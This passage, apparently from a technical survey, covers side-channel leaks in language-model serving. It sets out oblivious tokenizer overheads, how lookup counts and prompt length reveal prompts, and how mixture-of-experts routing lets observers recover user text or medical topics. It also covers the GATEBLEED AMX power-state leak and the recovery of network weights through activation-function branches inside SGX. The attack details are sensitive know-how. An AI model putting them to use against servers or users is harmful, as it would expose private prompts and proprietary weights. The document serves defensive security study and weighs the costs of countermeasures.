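On a 2,000-word prompt, the tokenizer and GPU can overlap little of their work, because the GPU cannot start until the first chunk is ready. Almost all of the tokenizer's 61 microseconds per word is therefore added to the time to first token (TTFT), which roughly doubles. On long prompts the GPU takes longer per word, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For the first three models, this gives the tokenizer enough time to prepare later chunks while the GPU processes earlier ones.

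Gemma-3-4B processes text so quickly that the GPU has to wait for the tokenizer. At 100,000 words, the calculated TTFT is 61/44, or about 1.4, times the unprotected TTFT. Gemma-3-12B has the same vocabulary but not this problem, so table size cannot be the main cause. A faster GPU would probably cause the same problem for other models, unless the CPU were also faster.

The comparison on long prompts slightly favours OTRO because the unprotected server probably tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU started, as it did in a separate test with many requests. The unprotected server could also have tokenized in chunks, but for Llama-3.1-8B that would save at most about 4% at 100,000 words.

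In the test with many requests, OTRO's throughput was 0.5% to 2.2% lower than the unprotected server's, depending on the load and the prompt length. Lee and colleagues also measured the 99th-percentile delay, which OTRO increased by 13% to 28% under light load. Near full load, where requests spent most of their time in a queue, the increase was 3.3% to 4.4%.

The copies used an extra 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory, which is a lot for a tokenizer but not for a server that runs language models. Startup took 2.0 to 4.7 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 2.2 seconds without protection.

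These results replace lower overhead figures from June, when Lee and colleagues reported a TTFT increase of at most about 4.5% and less than 0.5 GB of extra memory. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of OTRO or an attack on it, so all the figures come from its developers.

### What the number of lookups reveals

ORAM makes two prompts indistinguishable only if they need the same number of lookups. To measure how much this number reveals, Lee and colleagues took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They assumed that the operator has the list and wants to know which prompt a user sent. If all the prompts are equally likely, the operator starts with log₂ 20,000 = 14.29 bits of uncertainty.

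| What the operator observes | Bits revealed | Bits left | Equivalent number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14.29 | 20,000 |
| Length in bytes | 8.75 | 5.53 | 46 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 12.69 | 1.60 | 3 |
| Length and padded number of lookups | 8.76 | 5.52 | 46 |

The exact number of lookups reveals 3.94 bits beyond the length. Among prompts of the same length, the number varies with how common the words are and how they merge, and these small differences are enough to tell most of the candidates apart. A straight-line fit on length explains 99% of the variation in the number of lookups, but that mostly reflects the difference between long and short prompts.

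Padding removes nearly all of this extra information. When the tokenizer finishes a prompt, it makes dummy lookups until the current copy reaches its limit, so the operator learns only how many copies the prompt used. With a limit of 16,000 lookups, every prompt of up to about 5,000 bytes uses one copy, so most chat messages produce the same number of lookups. The operator then learns just 0.01 bits from the number of lookups beyond what the prompt's length reveals.

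In the worst case, padding adds almost 16,000 lookups, or 51 milliseconds at 3.2 microseconds each. The program could pass the tokens to the GPU first and make the dummy lookups afterwards, but an operator who noticed when the GPU started would then know roughly when the real lookups ended.

The 8.75 bits revealed by length measure how well length separates the prompts in this particular list, not how much of the text it reveals. In a list of 20 million prompts with a similar spread of lengths, length would reveal about as much, but around 15 bits would remain, or tens of thousands of candidates. Real prompts do not come from a list, and an enormous number of different texts have the same length. An attacker therefore cannot reconstruct an unknown prompt from a padded trace the way they can from an unprotected one.

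Length does matter if the operator already has a short list of candidate texts. For example, an operator who wants to know whether someone uploaded a particular leaked document can compare its length with the prompt's. Longer texts are easier to recognise because fewer of them share a length. For prompts of more than 500 bytes in the ShareGPT test, length alone left at most 1.1 bits of uncertainty.

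Padding every prompt to the model's maximum length would also hide this, but Lee and colleagues consider the overhead too high. They suggest sorting prompts into a few length classes instead. If a server rounded every length up to a power of two, from 1 byte to 512 kB, there would be 20 classes, and a prompt's class could reveal at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. The GPU would have to process the padding as well, because otherwise its running time would still depend on the real length.

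### The parts of the tokenizer that OTRO leaves exposed

OTRO hides which table entries the tokenizer reads, but Lee and colleagues say it does not protect against leaks through a data-dependent comparison, accesses to the buffer in which BPE merges a word, processing time or prompt length.

The buffer could be the most serious of these. It holds the current pieces of a word, and each merge changes a particular position. For "_BPE", the tokenizer first joins the pieces at positions 1 and 2, then those that started at positions 3 and 4. An observer who could see the positions would learn the order of the merges, though not the characters. An eight-character word can merge completely in 7! = 5,040 orders, so the order may narrow down the possible words considerably. Context could help the observer choose among the remaining words, as it did in the attack on the detokenizer.

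It is unclear how much of this an operator could observe. The buffer for a short word fills only a few cache lines, so several positions may look the same. Nobody appears to have tried to recover text from these accesses, but OTRO's security proof does not rule out doing so.

Masked selection would hide which position in the buffer each merge changes. For each merge, the program would go through every position in the word and use a mask to change only the right one. A 16-character word needs at most 15 merges, or 240 masked updates, which take far less time than its roughly 50 ORAM lookups. The program would also have to run all 15 rounds, with dummy lookups where necessary, even if the word stopped merging earlier. Masked selection can also hide the comparison that finds the pair with the lowest rank. Word lengths would remain visible unless the program padded the words too.

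### The detokenizer

The detokenizer is easier to protect because it needs only one lookup per user in each decode step, so a tree-based ORAM that is too slow for the tokenizer is fast enough. Lee and colleagues used Circuit ORAM, and the time between output tokens stayed within 1% of the unprotected figure, though the difference was about 2% on a busy server.

Every entry must be the same size, or the size of the read would reveal the length of the token's text. The longest entry in Lee and colleagues' table for Llama-3.1 is 256 bytes, so most entries are largely padding.

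This table is small enough that a full scan may be the better choice. Its 128,256 entries of 256 bytes take up 33 MB, which a server can read in 0.16 milliseconds at 200 GB/s. That would add 0.8% to the 21 milliseconds that a decode step took in the June tests. As with the embedding table, the program would have to divide the scan between several cores, because a single thread at 10 GB/s would add 16%. A scan also needs no stash, position map or reshuffling, so a programmer has fewer chances to make a mistake.

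Either method would hide the token from a program on the same core, like the one in the attack by Weiss and colleagues. A scan of 33 MB touches every set of the L1 cache for every token, so the program can no longer tell from the sets which token the model chose. It could still detect calls to the shared tokenizer library and count the output tokens.

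## Hiding which experts and weights are used

Dense layers read the same weights for every token, but many newer models reduce computation by reading only the weights selected for each token. The choice of weights can then reveal the token, much as the choice of a table row does.

An observer may want to learn the user's text or the model's weights. The choice of parameters leaks information about the text. The weights can also leak, which matters to a company that runs a private model on a rented server. Reading a secret weight from a fixed address reveals nothing about its value, but the program may leak information about it later if it branches on a number calculated from that weight.

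### How a model picks its experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the K experts with the highest scores. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. The router multiplies the token's current vector h by a matrix to get one score per expert. It converts the K highest scores into weights aᵢ that add up to 1, and the layer's output is

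y = sum of aᵢ × fᵢ(h) over the selected experts,

where fᵢ is the small network that makes up expert i.

With four experts, K = 2 and scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, the router selects experts 1 and 3. Their weights are e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) = 0.27. The program never reads experts 2 and 4.

Experts tend to specialise. In an experimental model described in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), the word "film" went to an expert that mostly handled words about films, and "December" went to one for the names of months. That model's router was designed to be easy to interpret, but *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that context also hardly affects the routing of most tokens in its more conventional models. An observer who sees which experts are used therefore learns a lot about the token.

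### What expert choices reveal

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 26 layers with 64 experts each and uses six experts per token in each layer. Its software groups a prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another. In prefill, an observer can therefore learn how many tokens each expert processed, but not which tokens. In decode, the model processes one token at a time, so the observer sees exactly which experts that token used.

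The token counts were enough to identify a patient's illness. Ding and colleagues wrote prompts about patients with one of 116 illnesses and trained a classifier on the counts. With exact counts and short prompts, the classifier identified the right illness 99.9% of the time if the prompts followed a known template and 56.5% of the time if they were free text, compared with 0.9% for guessing. When the researchers measured the counts through side channels, the success rate on templated prompts was 99.8% on both a CPU and a GPU. A model with only four experts per layer leaked much less, and the classifier was right for 9.5% of short free-text prompts.

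During decoding, the attack recovered 92.8% of response tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. It worked best when the classifier had been trained on similar text. Given the exact expert choices, accuracy on medical answers fell from 91.5% to 79.3% when the classifier was trained on a general collection of prompts.

The attacker needs considerable access. On the CPU, the attacking program has to run on the same core as the model and share its library of model code. On the GPU, it also needs access to performance counters, which an administrator can restrict. Other users running the same model add noise, and with three or more of them, the proportion of experts identified correctly fell from 99.2% to about 81% on the CPU and from 94.3% to about 68% on the GPU.

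The decode attacks monitor the shared library, so the observer does not need to see the experts' weights. Disguising the reads of those weights would not be enough to hide which experts are used if the program still skipped the unused ones.

Better software for interpreting the traces can recover more text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and selects four of 32 experts in each. A network that examined each token separately identified 63.1% of tokens, while one that read a whole 32-token passage at once identified 91.2%. Nuriyev and Kulp took the expert choices directly from the model, so these results assume perfect observations.

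Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 35,960 possible combinations of four experts, so the choice of combination can convey up to 15.1 bits. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 tokens takes at most 17.6 bits. The 24 layers repeat much of each other's information, but Nuriyev and Kulp put the upper limit for all of them together at 206 bits.

### Running every expert

The constant-time defence, equivalent to a full-table scan, runs all the experts for every token and uses masks to discard the outputs of those the router did not select. In the example with four experts, the program would also compute experts 2 and 4 but leave their results out of the sum. The layer's output stays the same, so the model needs no retraining. The router also has to pick the highest scores in constant time, which a sorting network can do.

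Running every expert requires reading far more data than scanning an embedding table, because the experts make up most of the model. Mistral AI states in *Mistral Large 4* (October 2026) that its model uses 49 billion of about 1.05 trillion parameters for each token, so running every expert would mean reading up to about 21 times as many. At 1 byte per parameter, on a group of GPUs that together read 20,000 GB/s, the minimum time per token for a single user would rise from 2.5 to 53 milliseconds. By comparison, scanning Llama-3.1-8B's embedding table added about 7%.

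Hiding the choice of experts with oblivious RAM would move more data than running every expert, because there are few experts and each is large. With 64 experts, a path in Path ORAM would have six buckets of four slots, so one access would read 24 expert-sized blocks and write 24. Fetching six experts would therefore move 288 blocks, whereas running every expert reads 64.

Running every expert adds much less overhead when the model processes many tokens together. If each token uses six of 64 experts at random, a batch of 64 tokens will need nearly all of them anyway, so running every expert hardly increases the amount of data the program reads. It does multiply the arithmetic by 64/6, or about 10.7. But a data-centre GPU can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and with 2-byte weights each token needs only about one operation per byte. For batches of up to about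 300 tokens, the GPU can therefore do the extra arithmetic while it waits for memory.

| Tokens processed together | Experts needed anyway | Slowdown of the expert layers if all 64 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10.7 times |
| 8 | 35 | 1.8 times |
| 64 | 64 | Almost none |
| 300 | 64 | Almost none |
| 3,000 | 64 | 10 times |

These figures are calculated for ideal hardware, and real software would do worse. Based on them, running every expert would probably be practical for a service with moderate batches, but not for a single user on a laptop. A busy service that processes thousands of tokens at once would incur almost the full overhead. Ding and colleagues mention balancing or padding the work as a possible defence, as do Nuriyev and Kulp, but neither group measured the overhead.

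### Decoy experts and fixed capacities

Running a few random experts alongside the real ones is cheaper but has the same weakness as decoy rows: the real experts are always among those that run. Suppose gpt-oss-20b ran 16 experts in each layer, of which 12 were decoys. This would quadruple the work in the expert layers. A wrong guess at the token would fit the observation only if all four of its experts happened to be among the 16, which has a probability of 1,820/35,960, or about 5%. If the layers were independent, the expected number of wrong tokens that still fitted after five layers would be

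201,088 × (1,820/35,960)⁵ ≈ 0.07.

Real layers are not independent, and the observer has to estimate which experts a token would use in its context. But the model's 24 layers and the surrounding words would help the observer. Nuriyev and Kulp tried a harsher kind of noise, replacing some of the observed experts with random ones, which removed part of the real signal. Accuracy fell, but they could still reconstruct text. They also suggest renumbering the experts from time to time, which would protect the text only until an observer worked out the new numbering.

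Large batches alone hide which experts the program used, because it used nearly all of them, but an observer can still count the tokens that each expert processed. Those counts revealed the illnesses in *MoEcho*. Mixing many users' tokens should blur the counts, although one user's long prompt can fill a batch.

The program can hide how many tokens each expert receives by giving every expert the same number of slots and filling the empty ones with dummy tokens. In a 256-token prompt with six of 64 experts used per token, an expert receives 24 tokens on average. Giving each expert 48 slots would double the work, and if an expert received more than 48 tokens, the layer would still have to leave some out, which changes the model's output. Preventing this completely would require 256 slots per expert, which is as much work as running every expert on every token.

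Some models avoid dummy tokens by using expert-choice routing. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the text, so all experts have the same load. The model has to be trained this way, and when decoding for one user, there is only one token to pick from. With any kind of fixed capacity, the program must also copy the tokens into the experts' slots obliviously, because an observer who could follow the copies would know the routing exactly.

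### Skipping neurons, layers and earlier text

Mixture of experts is one of several techniques that save time by using only the parts of the model that each text needs. Uniform access has to cover every part that any text might need, so it does the work that these techniques were meant to avoid.

Reading every neuron, instead of only the active ones, hides which are active but adds the most reads in models whose neurons are rarely active. In the models that Jo and colleagues profiled, it would multiply neuron reads by about 4 to 68. Hiding the choice of experts would not protect a system that also skips neurons within each expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the most important neurons inside an expert vary with the subject of the text, by more than routing alone can explain.

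Early exit stops the calculation at an intermediate layer once the model is confident of its answer. The stopping point reveals how confident the model was. To hide this, the program has to run the remaining layers and discard their results, so exiting early no longer saves any computation.

In sparse attention, the model reads only some of the earlier tokens. When it selects them by relevance, the memory addresses it reads reveal which earlier passages are related to the current one. Uniform access hides this by reading every earlier token. If the model normally reads 2,000 of 100,000 tokens, that means reading 50 times as many.

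A model can safely skip work if the choice of what to skip does not depend on the secret. If a developer permanently removes the least useful weights, the smaller model reads the same weights for every text. Attention that always covers the last 4,000 tokens is also safe, because which tokens it reads depends only on their position. A service could also let users choose between a shallow and a deep model, if that choice does not need to be secret.

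### Retrieving neurons without revealing which

TENNOR, the training system by Qu and colleagues, is designed to keep some of the saving from skipping neurons. It is meant for networks with very wide output layers, such as one that sorts Wikipedia articles into 30,938 categories. For each training example, it uses only the output neurons that are likely to respond strongly.

TENNOR finds these neurons by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar vectors the same hash. Each part of the hash is the position of the largest of eight numbers sampled from the vector. To avoid missing near matches, TENNOR also tries the positions of the second- and third-largest numbers in up to three parts of the hash, so a three-part hash gives 27 buckets to search. According to Qu and colleagues, this made a single hash table about as accurate as the usual 50.

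An ordinary program would go straight to those buckets and reveal which ones it needed. TENNOR instead works in four steps:

1. It makes a list of requested buckets for the whole batch, with the same number of requests for each example.
2. It arranges the requests in an oblivious hash table, using a sorting network.
3. It reads every bucket in order and uses masked selection to copy the neurons into the matching requests. Dummy neurons make all buckets the same size.
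4. It sorts the requests back into their original order, trains the retrieved neurons, merges the updates to duplicate copies and writes the results back with another full pass.

Qu and colleagues prove that someone who knew only the public settings could generate a memory trace that no feasible calculation could distinguish from the real one. These settings include the batch size, the network's dimensions and the positions of the non-zero inputs. The proof does not cover timing or power attacks. It also does not cover changes made by the compiler, so they compiled the program without optimisation as a precaution.

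Using 44 threads, TENNOR took 248 seconds to process a batch of 32 examples from the 30,938-category data set. One pass through the training data would take about 30 hours. For the largest data set, with 325,056 categories, Qu and colleagues extrapolate to 24,364 hours, or 2.8 years. Sorting took most of the time, and reading through all the buckets took only a small fraction.

They mainly compare their method with Path ORAM, but dense multiplication also has a uniform access pattern and would probably be much faster than either. In the smallest test, the first layer has about 26 million weights, and using all of them for every example would add at most 0.17 seconds to a batch. The wide output layer has 7.9 million, so a dense pass through it should take about 0.05 seconds at the same speed, and training needs roughly three such passes. Hiding which neurons the program retrieves therefore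 seems to take far longer than using them all.

### A leak from the processor's power saving

Making memory addresses uniform does not hide when the processor does its arithmetic. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in AMX, the matrix-multiplication unit in the cores of Intel's recent server processors. To save power, the processor switches off parts of AMX in stages when no program is using it. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles when the unit is fully on and up to 20,000 when it has to wake from the deepest stage.

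An attacker who runs a program on the same core as the model can time a single AMX multiplication, which is slower if AMX has not been used recently. A fast result means the model used AMX recently. The delay occurs even for instructions that do not touch memory, so the attack neither depends on memory addresses nor reveals them. It also works when AMX runs inside an enclave, the protected environment that SGX provides.

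Kalyanapu and colleagues used this mainly for membership inference, finding out whether an example was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen, so a model with early exits stops sooner on them and leaves AMX idle for longer. The attack was right 81% of the time for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and 99.72% for an image-recognition network. It also identified the chosen expert in a mixture-of-experts model with 100% accuracy.

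To hide which experts it used or whether it exited early, a program has to multiply by the weights of the unused parts as well as read them. Only reading them would make the addresses uniform and save the arithmetic, but the pauses in AMX use would still show what the program had skipped.

Even that may not be enough on every processor. Kalyanapu and colleagues mention an earlier attack, Thor, which exploited the fact that in AMX's lowest power state, the time a multiplication takes depends on how many of its inputs are zero. In that state, dense multiplication breaks the rule against variable-time instructions.

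Disabling simultaneous multithreading does not help, because the attacker and the model can still take turns on the core. Kalyanapu and colleagues recommend turning AMX off whenever the processor switches programs, so that the attacker always finds it in the same state. This increased power consumption by 2% to 12%, depending on how often the programs alternated. This defence would not hide an early exit from someone who can time the whole response.

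### Weights recovered through activation functions

The attack in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) targets the weights instead of the text. The attacker operates the server, can send inputs to a network inside an SGX enclave, and uses the SGX-Step tool to interrupt the enclave after every instruction. The attacker can then count the instructions the program executes on each memory page.

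The leak came from the exponential function, which many activation functions use. The version in Intel's software library for SGX returns early if the input exceeds 88.72168, because the result would be too large to represent. An attacker can recognise this case because it takes only 17 instructions.

Suppose the program multiplies the attacker's input by a secret weight before calling the function. The attacker varies the input until the early return just begins, say at 3.2164. The weight must then be 88.72168/3.2164, or about 27.58. For a neuron with several inputs, each such search gives one equation,

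w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 88.72168,

where the attacker knows every x. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, including the constant b (the bias), so 12 suitable equations are enough. In practice, Spielman and colleagues also used the threshold for results that are too small, because equations with only one threshold did not give usable solutions.

On a small network that predicts insurance costs, the attack recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer. With 20 search steps per unknown, or about 24,000 runs of the network, the average error was below 1%, although some weights were much less accurate. Deeper layers were harder to recover because the attacker cannot choose their inputs freely. In another network, the attack found 35 equations for the five unknowns of a second-layer neuron, but could not determine the signs needed to solve them.

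A language model would be a harder target because its users choose tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, and it normalises the values between layers, which Spielman and colleagues say might prevent the fast search. They did not test the attack on a language model.

The survey of common software found that safety often depended on incidental details of compilation. In one library, ReLU had no branches at the default optimisation setting but did when optimisation was off. PyTorch's sigmoid called a standard exponential function that leaked. PyTorch's softmax was safe only if the processor reported support for vector instructions, and inside SGX the operator could falsify that report.

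The remedy is to compute the activation without branches, using masks or vector instructions for the exceptional cases. This needs no ORAM, because there is no secret table entry to fetch. Spielman and colleagues did not measure the overhead, but it should be small. Llama-3.1-8B computes about 459,000 activations per token in its feed-forward layers. Even 20 extra instructions per activation would add about 9 million, compared with roughly 15 billion operations for the rest of the model. Vectorised code, which handles many activations at once, may well be faster than the branching version.
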